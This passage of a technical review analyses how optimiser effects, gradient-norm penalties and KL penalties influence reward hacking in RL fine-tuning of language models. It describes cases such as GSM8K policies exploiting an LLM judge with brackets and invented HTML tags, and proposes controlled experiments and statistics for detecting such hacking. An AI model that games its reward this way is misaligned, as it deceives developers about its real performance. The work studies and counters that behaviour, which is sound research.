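The explicit version computes the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once after a small move of size $\varepsilon\nabla L$ towards higher loss. The difference estimates the Hessian times the gradient:

$$d = \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon\nabla L) - \nabla L(\theta)}{\varepsilon} \approx H\nabla L, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - h\Big(\nabla L + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,d\Big),$$

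where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. The extra gradient raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when writing the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues first used it on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of responses that beat a reference answer.

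| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward-based training | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

In three runs of the whole process for the 1.5B model, each with a new reward model, the gradient-norm penalty beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points. With the most accurate reward model, where there was less to exploit, resets did better than both penalties.

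The largest effects were on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. This table gives true accuracy in per cent, including for runs where a rule checked the answers instead of the judge.

| Reward and policy size | Before | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient-norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
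| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without regularisation, policies learned to exploit the judge by producing many brackets and invented HTML tags. The 1.5B policy ended up much less accurate than when it started, and the gradient-norm penalty prevented this drop.

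The advantage over the KL penalty is harder to interpret. For the 0.5B policy, the gap is 17 points with the judge and 12 with the rule, so much of it probably arose because the KL penalty limited learning rather than because it allowed more hacking. Ackermann and colleagues reused the strengths of both penalties from earlier experiments without tuning them. They also used a higher learning rate with the gradient-norm penalty and don't report trying that rate with the KL penalty on these problems.

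On MATH, a harder set of problems with a rule-based reward, the penalty raised final accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Without it, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after step 250, while accuracy on the easiest rose slightly. Ackermann and colleagues count this as a form of reward hacking, but it may just be uneven learning, since the developer also wants correct answers to easy questions.

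### What reused responses leave out

The penalty in these experiments differs from the one in the theory. To save time, Ackermann and colleagues computed the second gradient on responses already sampled from the unperturbed policy, without correcting for the change of policy. Like the shortcut for measuring curvature described earlier, this leaves out the products of $\nabla\log\pi$ with itself, so no penalty remains for the two-answer policy.

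*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) analyses sharpness-aware minimisation, a closely related method that moves to a slightly worse nearby point and uses the gradient from there. In this analysis, the flattening comes from the products, while the remaining term roughly cancels because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Reusing responses without a correction therefore drops the products, which should matter most.

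In an appendix experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR with four penalty strengths and one random seed per setting. The best win rate was 58.4% with reused responses, 54.6% with corrected ones and 53.0% with fresh ones. They attribute the weaker result for fresh responses to noise. That is plausible for strong penalties, but not at a strength of 0.001, where fresh responses scored 49.3% and reused ones 58.4%. Their pseudocode combines two gradients, $g_1$ and $g_2$, into the update $g_1 + \gamma(g_2 - g_1)/\varepsilon$. When $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.001, the update equals $g_2$, which should be about as noisy as an ordinary gradient.

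The method may work for some reason other than a smaller gradient norm, but one seed per setting is too few to tell. All these scores are below the 62.2% that GRPO reached with a KL penalty on the same model and task, although the runs may differ in length and tuning.

### Does ordinary training supply enough of the penalty?

Success with an explicit penalty doesn't show that ordinary training already penalises the gradient norm enough to help. The implicit correction from plain gradient steps is $\frac{h}{2}H\nabla L$ and the explicit one is $\frac{\gamma}{2}d$, so they match when $\gamma = h$. Ackermann and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000005 with the penalty. On AlpacaFarm, they searched penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 for the two smaller models, which is 200 to 20,000 times the implicit strength. Their pseudocode uses $\gamma$ where the formula has $\gamma/2$, which would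 double both ratios. Plain steps at that learning rate would therefore penalise the gradient norm far too weakly.

But Ackermann and colleagues trained with Adam, which breaks the equivalence. Adam's finite-step correction usually works against smaller gradients, and its learning rate isn't comparable with plain gradient descent's. In the optimiser comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, SGD needed a step size of about 0.1 to match AdamW with a step size of one millionth. By the same formula, SGD at 0.1 has an implicit strength of 0.1, the top of the range that Ackermann and colleagues searched. This comparison is rough because the models and rewards differ, but it makes SGD a good candidate for testing whether the implicit penalty reduces hacking.

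Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found in *Wrong the Same Way* that hacking under Adam rose with the step size, whereas it should fall if larger steps supplied a useful penalty. They trained a tiny transformer on single-digit multiplication, with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. The model was small enough for them to compute exact gradients and the probability of every possible response.

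When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, that answer's share of the rewarded responses rose by 0.03 on average at a learning rate of 0.001, within the margin of error, and by 0.60 at 0.003. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, hacking fell in all ten runs at the three smallest learning rates and rose in all ten at the two largest. Every run took 400 steps, so larger steps also meant more training, but these runs provide no evidence that Adam's finite steps protect against hacking.

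### Which reward errors matter

Ackermann and colleagues conclude only that the Bradley-Terry loss is lower, but a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on training under gradient flow. If each response has its own logit, that logit changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage, so an error's effect depends on how likely the response is and whether its reward is above the current average.

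Suppose a policy gives the right answer with probability 0.1, a particular wrong answer B with probability 0.3, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. The right answer earns a reward of 1, and wrong answers other than B earn 0. The table shows what happens as the reward for B varies.

| Reward for B | Expected reward | Rate for right answer | Rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | +0.090 | −0.030 |
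| 0.05 | 0.115 | +0.089 | −0.020 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | +0.072 | +0.096 |
| 1.2 | 0.46 | +0.054 | +0.222 |

A reward of 0.05 for B is a benign error because B still scores below average and loses probability. At 0.6, the right answer still has the highest reward, but B gains probability faster, and training can stall there. At 1.2, B has the highest reward, and the result is reward hacking.

A scoring error can even help. If B is half right and deserves 0.6, scoring it 0 means training no longer pulls the model towards B, so the model learns the right answer faster. Shang and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could leave the model following only the easy one. Rewarding only complete success let it learn both.

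Errors on very unlikely responses are also benign at first, because they barely affect the gradient. But this guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, so a loophole may begin to matter if training continues long enough.

The Bradley-Terry loss ignores most of these distinctions. It weights pairs by how often the policy produces them, but it penalises the reward model's errors even when they would help training. Shang and colleagues also trained four language models with 13 reward models each, to test whether accuracy at ranking responses predicted which reward model would work best. A version of accuracy that did not count harmless errors usually predicted better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with the true improvement stayed below 0.4.

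### Flat but wrong maxima

A gradient-norm penalty can also favour a maximum that is flat but wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this but say they know of no reward with such maxima. For a softmax policy, such maxima are easy to find. In the last row of the table, the gradient norm is about 0.36, compared with 0.11 when B earns nothing, because B earns much more than the other responses. Once the policy always answers B, the reward no longer varies and the gradient is zero. Such a difference in reward would also explain why the gradient norm rose as hacking began in the unregularised GSM8K runs.

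The two-answer policy shows how a penalty could nevertheless stop a hack. Let $p$ be the probability of whichever answer earns the reward. With an objective of $J - c\,\|\nabla J\|^2$, the gradient for the logit is

$$p(1-p)\,\big[1 - 2c\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\big].$$

If $c$ is above about 5.2, this turns negative near $p = 0.21$, so a rare answer can't become common, whether it is a hack or correct. Above $p = 0.5$ the penalty pushes $p$ up, so a policy that already prefers the hack moves towards it faster. The penalty therefore offers the most protection when the starting model rarely hacks and already does the task reasonably well.

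Li and colleagues give a clear example of a flat but wrong maximum. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, training with plain SGD ended with every rewarded response giving that answer and a true accuracy of zero. A policy that always gives this answer earns the full reward on all 64 problems, so its gradient is zero and the penalty does not push it away from this maximum.

A KL penalty has a different risk, because it ties the policy to the starting model's mixture of right and wrong answers. In the version where each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training without a KL penalty greatly reduced hacking. A KL coefficient of 0.3 brought hacking back to its starting level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

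## Experiments that isolate an implicit term in a training run

Reference resets, larger learning rates and explicit penalties each change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change reduced reward hacking. A cleaner experiment alters one feature of the optimiser, keeps the reward and the coded loss fixed, and checks whether the model's behaviour shifts as predicted. There are six useful tests like this. Each can give a misleading positive result, but usually for different reasons, so agreement between several tests is more convincing than any one of them. The developer should decide in advance what to measure, such as the average response length on a fixed set of prompts.

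### Halving the step size

One experiment repeats the same training several times, halving the step size and doubling the number of steps each time. If the step size introduces a first-order correction, the measured quantity $q$ depends on the step size $h$ roughly as $q(h) = q_0 + ch$, where $q_0$ is the value that infinitely small steps would give. The gap between $q$ and $q_0$ should then halve each time. The numbers below are invented. They describe a model that wrote 250 tokens per response before being trained with plain SGD.

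| Step size | Steps | Average response length | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 250 | 330.2 | |
| 0.2 | 500 | 311.8 | −18.4 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 303.2 | −8.6 |

The changes roughly halve. If the last halving of the step size removed half of the remaining gap, another 8.6 tokens are left, which puts the value at zero step size at 294.6. The same calculation from the first two rows gives 293.4, so a straight line fits well. At a step size of 0.4, finite steps therefore account for about 36 of the 80 extra tokens. The rest would remain however small the steps, so they must come from the reward, the coded loss or the choice between equally rewarded policies. But extrapolation magnifies noise, so if each average has a standard error of 2 tokens, the extrapolated value has a standard error of about 4.5.

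Halving the step size also changes three other things unless the developer adjusts them.

A run with half the learning rate and twice as many steps uses twice as many responses at the same batch size, and its accumulated noise has half the variance. Under plain SGD, halving that run's batch size makes both quantities match the other run's. In GRPO, the smaller batch should have fewer prompts but the same group size, because group size affects how much weight hard prompts get.

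The learning-rate schedule has to stretch too, so that a warm-up of 20 steps becomes 40. In the supervised fine-tuning experiments of *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026), changing the batch size also changed the number of steps. The paper left out warm-up, which made little difference to accuracy, but found that a decaying learning rate could lower accuracy by about 5%.

Halving Adam's step size also halves the amount of training its memory covers, unless the decay rates are raised. With $\beta = 0.9$, the gradients in its momentum are nine steps old on average. To cover the same amount of training with half-sized steps, $\beta$ must rise to about 0.947 and $\rho$, the decay rate for squared gradients, from 0.999 to about 0.9995. Adam's correction depends on the step size times the length of its memory, so with these new settings it stays the same and only the error from the individual steps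 shrinks. With the original settings, both shrink. Comparing the two versions shows how much of an effect comes from memory.

Adam also complicates the choice of batch size. When noise dominates the gradients, a smaller batch raises $\sqrt v$, which Adam divides by, and so shrinks the average update. Halving the step size then requires a quarter of the batch size, four times as many steps, and moving averages with four times as long a memory. Plain SGD is simpler to use and can train language models well under GRPO.

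Rounding can produce a false positive. If a training program stores its weights only in bfloat16, smaller steps may be rounded away, and the effect will shrink because the model has stopped learning.

### Changing the batch size and reusing responses

Finite steps produce a correction even with exact gradients, whereas the effects of sampling noise shrink as the batch grows. Doubling the number of prompts per batch while keeping the step size and number of steps fixed therefore helps to separate the two. The table shows the expected effect of each cause, to first order, assuming the batch size stays the same in the first test.

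| Cause | Half the step size, twice the steps | Twice the batch, same steps | Fresh responses for every update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite steps | Halves | No change | No change |
| Sampling noise | Halves | Halves | Changes if the run reused responses |
| Clipping | Shrinks | Shrinks if noise was causing it | Disappears |
| Coded loss | No change | No change | No change |

Comparisons between fresh and reused responses are easily confounded. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one, two or four updates per batch of responses. More updates made entropy fall faster under the usual clipping range and rise faster with a higher upper limit. But the extra updates came from splitting the batch, so four updates apparently meant noisier gradients and four times as many steps at the same learning rate. The extra parameter movement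 alone could speed up a change in entropy in either direction.

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes a better-controlled comparison of two runs, each of which trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 800 updates on 128 responses per update. The first run sampled new responses before every update, while the second sampled 512 at a time and split them across four updates. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 28.45% for the first run and 26.80% for the second. Neither run used a response twice, so the comparison measures the effect of training on responses from a slightly outdated policy. A third run, with four updates on each batch of 128 responses, would show what repetition adds, although it would also use only a quarter as many responses.

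The order of the mini-batches is another source of variation. Smith and colleagues point out that a developer can remove it by going through the mini-batches once, then again in reverse. To second order in the step size, this has the same effect as averaging over every possible order, so the developer doesn't need many shuffled runs.

### Swapping one part of the optimiser

An experimenter can find out which part of AdamW affects behaviour by removing momentum, division by gradient size or weight decay, one at a time, while keeping the loss, prompts and batch size fixed. Each version needs its own, equally thorough search for a good step size.

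Models trained with different optimisers should be compared at equal reward rather than after an equal number of steps, because optimisers learn at different speeds. Suppose that after 200 steps one model has 60% accuracy and writes 400 tokens per response, while another has 70% accuracy and writes 450. If the first model also writes 450 tokens once it reaches 70%, the optimiser changed only the speed of learning. Accuracy should be measured on held-out prompts and averaged over neighbouring checkpoints, because the first checkpoint to cross a threshold often does so by chance.

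A finer test is to freeze Adam's $v$ partway through training, so that each parameter keeps its own scaling but the scaling no longer responds to new gradients. If the behaviour stays the same, the scaling matters more than its continued updating.

By this standard, Mukherjee and colleagues compared the right four optimisers, but they stopped the runs after about the same number of steps and reported their main results as single scores, without a spread across seeds. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that SGD can replace AdamW, but weak evidence about how each optimiser component affects a model's behaviour.

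A simple training method makes such tests easier to interpret. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) starts with one response per prompt, a batch of 32 and the raw reward instead of an advantage, then adds features separately. This baseline has no groups, so GRPO's divisions can't affect the comparison, but the results may not carry over to runs that use groups.

### Adding the predicted term to the loss

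If the theory is right, a run with small steps should behave like one with large steps once the developer adds the missing term to its loss. For plain gradient descent, the term is the gradient-norm penalty. A run with step size $h$ already supplies a penalty of $h/4$, so imitating a larger step size $h'$ requires adding

$$\frac{h'-h}{4}\,\|\nabla L\|^2.$$

Smith and colleagues' image experiment followed this logic and found that the best penalty strength equalled the best step size. That match is stronger evidence than the gain in accuracy, because many kinds of regularisation improve accuracy but few theories predict how strong the penalty should be.

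Their scores warrant some caution because each is the average of the best five of seven runs, using the highest test accuracy each run ever reached. If scores follow a normal distribution, dropping the worst two of seven raises the average by about 0.42 standard deviations, so settings with more varied results get a larger boost.

Two controls would make the test stricter. One reverses the sign of the added term, which should push behaviour the other way. The other replaces the term's gradient with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector works equally well, the model is responding to disturbance in general. Rosca and Deisenroth show that several modified flows can match the same step equally well to this order, so even a clean success wouldn't prove that the formula is unique.

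The penalty is also harder to compute in reward-based training. Penalising the squared norm of a sampled gradient also penalises sampling noise, which training on fresh responses doesn't do on average. The correction to imitate is $H\nabla L$, a product of two averages. A developer can estimate it without this bias by computing $H$ from one set of responses and $\nabla L$ from another. For Adam, the added term must match Adam's own correction, which usually has the opposite sign. Ackermann and colleagues didn't emulate the implicit term in their experiments, since they trained with Adam and used far stronger penalties.

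### Constant and random rewards

If the reward is constant, it equals the group mean, so every advantage in GRPO is zero and any remaining change in the weights must come from the KL penalty, weight decay or the optimiser's stored state. In PPO, the advantages may not be zero at first, because the learned baseline can differ from the constant.

Switching to constant rewards in the middle of a run shows the effect of the optimiser's accumulated momentum. With $\beta = 0.9$, this momentum keeps moving the parameters by 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on times the last step before the switch, for a total of about nine such steps. Later movement comes from the KL penalty and weight decay.

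Adam can exaggerate the KL penalty in this test because it divides each update by the square root of $v$, its running average of squared gradients. Once the reward gradients have decayed out of $v$, only the penalty's small gradients remain in it, and Adam takes steps of nearly normal length whatever the KL coefficient. The decay takes thousands of steps after a mid-run switch to constant rewards, but a run that starts with constant rewards has the problem from the beginning. Plain SGD avoids it because it doesn't rescale gradients this way.

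Random rewards keep the sampling noise but remove any link between reward and response. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used them to study how much models could improve without being told which answers were right. They trained checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 on generated arithmetic problems. Their account of the method shows how even this control can push the model in directions unrelated to the reward.

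The training code took a single update per group, so every probability ratio should have been exactly 1. But in three sets of experiments, 1,057 of 434,000 steps had at least one token whose ratio fell outside the clipping range. The code computed the old probabilities with the model in evaluation mode and the new ones in training mode, and the two calculations apparently sometimes gave different results.

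Another push comes from the penalty for leaving the reference model. Mao and colleagues put the estimator $K_1$ in the loss, where its gradient averages to zero if the tokens come from the policy itself. But they sampled only from the most likely tokens, those that together make up 95% of the probability. If $N$ is the set of tokens that can appear, the average gradient is

$$\sum_{a\in N}\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(N)}\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = \nabla\log\pi(N).$$

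Minimising this penalty lowers the total probability of $N$ and moves that probability to tokens the sampler never picks. Averaging over responses of different lengths can add further bias. Mao and colleagues warn that the terms may not cancel. The runs with correct rewards had no such penalty, so the two conditions differed in more than their rewards.

A paired version of the test removes much of the noise. The experimenter updates the model on one set of responses with coin-flip rewards, then returns to the starting parameters and repeats the update with every 0 and 1 swapped. The swap reverses every advantage. Under plain SGD, the reward's contributions to the two updates cancel exactly, so the average of the two new parameter vectors differs from the starting parameters only by the other terms in the update. Any difference between the average behaviour of the two models and the behaviour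 of a model with the averaged parameters is a second-order effect of noise, like the entropy changes under random rewards.

### Tracking features that the reward ignores

The remaining test checks for changes in features that the reward doesn't measure, such as length, tone or how often the model refuses a request. The experimenter repeats the training run several times, changing only the seed, and scores these features on the same prompts before and after each run. A systematic push should move a feature in the same direction in most runs, whereas the direction of random drift should vary between runs. If there were no push, the chance of a feature moving in the same direction in all of eight runs would be only 0.8%.

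Mao and colleagues' results include a good example of drift. They asked the model to put its answer on a separate line after a marker, but the random reward did not depend on this format. Two runs from the same checkpoint ended with 87.0% and 89.5% of answers correct. The first never used the marker, and the second used it in 98% of responses. A developer who saw only one of these runs could easily and wrongly conclude that the optimiser favours its format.

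A consistent shift can still come from the reward itself. If longer answers are right more often, for example, the reward favours length indirectly. Researchers can check this by comparing the advantages of longer and shorter responses to the same prompt. Even if longer responses don't get higher advantages, the exact reward gradient can change length or refusals because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same parameters. A consistent shift is therefore only a candidate for an implicit term, and halving the step size or changing the optimiser shows whether the optimiser is responsible.

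Tracking many features also produces false alarms. With 20 features and a 5% threshold, an average of one will cross it by chance. Mao and colleagues used Holm's correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. They also acknowledge choosing their main analyses after seeing the results, and no correction can fully make up for that.

### How many runs a comparison needs

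Suppose scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$, and the developer wants to detect a true difference $d$ between two settings. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, each setting needs about

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{d^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

runs. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A 1-point difference with a 1-point spread therefore needs about 16 runs per setting, or 17 with an exact $t$-test. Only the ratio of spread to difference matters, so with a 5-point spread, a 5-point difference also needs about 16 runs, a 3-point difference about 44 and a 2-point difference about 98.

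With only one run per setting, the scores must differ by 2.77 standard deviations to exceed the variation between seeds. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, uses this threshold.

A spread of 1 point is realistic for some runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models on coding problems with three seeds per setting, and found a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and about half a point or less at 32 billion. Agents that carry out tasks on a computer can vary much more. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) calculates that it would take about 46 runs per setting to distinguish two of its settings, which differ by 0.18 with a spread of about 0.3.

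These estimates are uncertain because few studies have enough runs to measure the spread well. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* warns that its seed requirements, based on six runs, are accurate only to an order of magnitude. If scores are normally distributed and six runs suggest that 16 seeds are needed, the true number could be anywhere from 6 to about 95.

What changes between runs also matters. *Teach it to stop* used three separate draws of training data with eight seeds each and found that the seed explained at most 10% of the variance. Most of the variance came from the data draw and from unexplained differences between runs. Evaluating one model repeatedly does not measure how much results vary when it is trained again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same training recipe with different seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the evaluation's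 sampling variance.

Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. If both settings use the same starting weights and prompt order, and their scores correlate at 0.5, about 8 pairs are enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation. The correlation may be much lower in reward-based training, because the two policies soon produce different responses.

By these standards, establishing the 1.65-point gain from fresh responses in *FlashREINFORCE* would take about six runs per version if the spread were 1 point. Most differences in average score in Mukherjee and colleagues' optimiser comparison are smaller than 2.77 points, so single runs could not establish them even with that modest spread.

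Mao and colleagues used up to 32 seeds per condition, an unusually large number, but their results varied widely. At one checkpoint, four of eight random-reward runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, while the other four averaged about 10%. The standard deviation was at least 32 points, so detecting a 10-point difference in the average would take more than 160 runs per condition. When results split into two groups like this, comparing how often runs succeed is better. That also takes many runs, since eight failures out of eight are compatible with a success rate of up to 37%.

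Their clearest result came from training one checkpoint with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, with 32 seeds per condition. When the prompt included instructions for solving a mathematics problem, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instructions, no run scored above 23% at any evaluation. The prompt can therefore determine what random rewards do to a model, so it is important to keep prompts identical when comparing optimisers.

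### Measuring gradient norms and curvature

Training programs often log the norm of the sampled gradient, which includes noise. If the sampled gradient is $\hat g = g + e$, where the error $e$ averages to zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|e\|^2.$$

A rise in the logged norm may therefore mean only that the responses have become more varied, which matters to developers who use the norm as a warning of reward hacking. They can remove the bias by computing gradients $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ from two independent sets of prompts and taking their inner product, whose expected value is $\|g\|^2$. Individual estimates can be negative when noise dominates, so developers need to average many of them.

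Curvature takes more work. The product of the Hessian $H$ with a unit vector $v$ needs two gradients:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

One can find the largest curvature by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $H$ and rescaling it to length 1, which gradually turns the vector towards the direction of greatest curvature. If both gradients reuse the unperturbed policy's responses, each response must be weighted by its probability ratio, as explained earlier.

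Twenty repetitions take 40 gradient calculations. At the 60 milliseconds per policy update in Ackermann and colleagues' runs, these would take about 2.4 seconds, compared with 7.4 seconds to write the responses. Larger models and more responses increase the time, but an occasional measurement is still practical. Checking the size of the finite-step correction takes even less compute, since it needs only the product of $H$ with the gradient. Training on an explicit penalty takes more because the extra work recurs at every step. Smith and colleagues put the overhead of differentiating their penalty at 5 to 10 times.

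Memory and precision can be bigger obstacles. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each vector of 32-bit numbers takes 32 gigabytes. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the perturbation moves a typical weight by about 0.000001, which is far too little to change a bfloat16 weight of 0.01. Both gradient calculations therefore need 32-bit weights for this measurement.

Noise also inflates the estimate of the largest curvature, because the search favours directions in which the curvature estimated from the sampled responses happens to be large. To correct this, one can find the direction $u$ with one set of responses and measure $u^\top Hu$ with a second. On average, this gives the true curvature along $u$, which can't exceed the largest curvature in absolute value.

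For Adam, the relevant matrix is $D^{-1/2}HD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing $\sqrt v + \varepsilon$ for each parameter, and $\varepsilon$ is Adam's small constant. If $v$ changes slowly and gradients are exact, momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ raises the stability limit on a quadratic loss from $2/h$ to $38/h$. A developer who compares the unscaled curvature with $2/h$ could therefore badly misjudge how close an Adam run is to instability.

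## Recovering the effective reward and comparing it with the intended one

Halving the step size or swapping the optimiser can reveal an implicit push, but a developer also needs to know how large it is compared with the reward. The developer could estimate this by inferring the effective reward from the trained policy. The effective reward is the reward function that would explain the policy if training had reached its optimum.

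### Working backwards from probabilities

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ maximises

$$F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Define a policy $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z,$$

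and putting this into $F$ gives

$$F(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. The formula for $r(y)$ then works in reverse. If we treat the trained policy as an optimum, its effective reward is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + C(x).$$

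The constant $C(x)$ is unknown but the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them.

Suppose two responses, A and B, have equal stated rewards. Each starts with a probability of 0.5, and training ends with A at 0.8 and B at 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the effective reward of A exceeds that of B by $0.1 \times \log 4 \approx 0.139$. Since the stated rewards are equal, training ended as though A had a hidden bonus of 0.139.

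The same probabilities with $\beta = 0.001$ would give a gap of only 0.0014. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by it. A small effective bonus can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour, so it helps to report the log-ratio, here $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, alongside the bonus.

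### Finding the features behind a gap

Individual gaps between the effective and stated rewards are hard to interpret, but a linear regression can show whether they vary with a feature such as length or format. The regression uses several responses to each prompt. For each response, the gap is $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{trained}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ minus the stated reward, up to a term $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the gaps and the features removes this term before the regression is fitted.

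For example, four correct answers to one prompt might have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens and log-ratios of −0.6, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The least-squares slope of log-ratio on length is 0.0034 per token. With $\beta = 0.1$, training acted as though every extra 100 tokens added 0.034 to the reward.

Subtracting each prompt's average matters in practice. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Pooled over all prompts in the AlpacaEval benchmark, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, the four state-of-the-art models favoured short responses after the correction, and three of them had a larger length bias than before.

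Training can also appear to reward or penalise length when it does neither. Suppose it shifts next-token probabilities in random directions, by a KL divergence of 0.001 per token, without changing how long responses tend to be. If the responses come from the reference model, the average log-ratio is about −0.1 for 100 tokens and −1 for 1,000, which looks like a penalty on length. If they come from the trained policy, the signs flip and it looks like a bonus.

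Counting avoids this problem. If 40% of the right answers have more than 300 tokens before training and 60% do afterwards, training has raised the odds of a long answer by a factor of 2.25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the effective bonus for a long answer is $0.1 \times \log 2.25 \approx 0.081$.

A regression on one run can't separate a lasting bias from random drift, such as the chance differences in answer format between Mao and colleagues' runs. The developer should fit the regression to each seed separately and average the estimates. If eight seeds give an average length bonus of 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the average is about three times its standard error. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same average is about equal to its standard error and could easily be drift.

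### Where the formula breaks down

Unfinished training makes the stated reward look weaker than it was. In the earlier KL example with $\beta = 0.1$, the best two-answer policy was right 99.995% of the time. If training stops when the policy is right 90% of the time, the effective reward for being right is $0.1 \times \log 9 \approx 0.22$ instead of 1. The missing 0.78 is due to stopping early rather than to any bias.

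Real runs can stop much further from the optimum. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO with $\beta = 0.02$ and, in their strongest setting, a penalty of 0.08 per token. Even if GRPO's division by the standard deviation shrank that penalty tenfold, the optimal policy would favour a response over one 34 tokens longer by a factor about 800,000 times that of the reference model. Average length fell by only 34 tokens, from 204 to 170, so inferring the penalty as if this run had reached the optimum would greatly understate it.

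Comparing only responses with equal stated rewards only partly fixes the problem. In the earlier example of two right answers, exact gradient flow raised the ratio of A to B from 2 to about 14, although both earned the same reward. If a run with $\beta = 0.001$ stopped at that point, the formula would give A a bonus of about 0.002, which would disappear if training continued to the optimum.

The code must also implement the KL penalty correctly. With the estimator $K_3$ in the loss, the two-answer policy settles at 95.2% however long training lasts, so the formula gives an effective reward of 0.30 instead of 1.

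**Limited capacity** causes a different kind of error, because the derivation assumes the policy can set every probability independently. If a model can only raise the probabilities of a right answer and a similar wrong one together, in the same proportion, both answers have the same log-ratio and the formula assigns them the same reward.

Without a KL penalty, $\beta$ is zero, so every effective reward is also zero. The log-ratios still show what training changed, but they cannot be converted into units of reward.

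Training on other prompts can also change a log-ratio. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one update affects a response that was not in the training example, assuming only the model's final layer changes. The effect depends on which tokens that response shares with the one in the example. If an update makes "Yes" more likely as a reply, it can make "Sure" less likely in a similar context, because the probabilities of all possible replies must sum to one.

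In one experiment, four small language models were trained to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. The log-ratios, used as rewards, ranked every original pair correctly but only about 2% of paraphrased pairs. A separate scoring layer trained on the same language models ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly. So the log-ratios accurately described how the policy had changed, but it would have been a mistake to read them as a preference for agreement.

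The results on ordinary data were less extreme. After training on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences, the log-ratio ranked 64.6% of new pairs correctly and the scoring layer 75.2%. When the responses were paraphrased or translated, the figures were 60.2% and 66.5%. On mathematics and code, the log-ratio did better, at 72.0% against 62.1%. These models learned directly from pairs of responses, so the figures may not carry over to reinforcement learning. But the competition between tokens comes from softmax and applies to any language model. A developer can check for its effect by repeating the regression on paraphrases.

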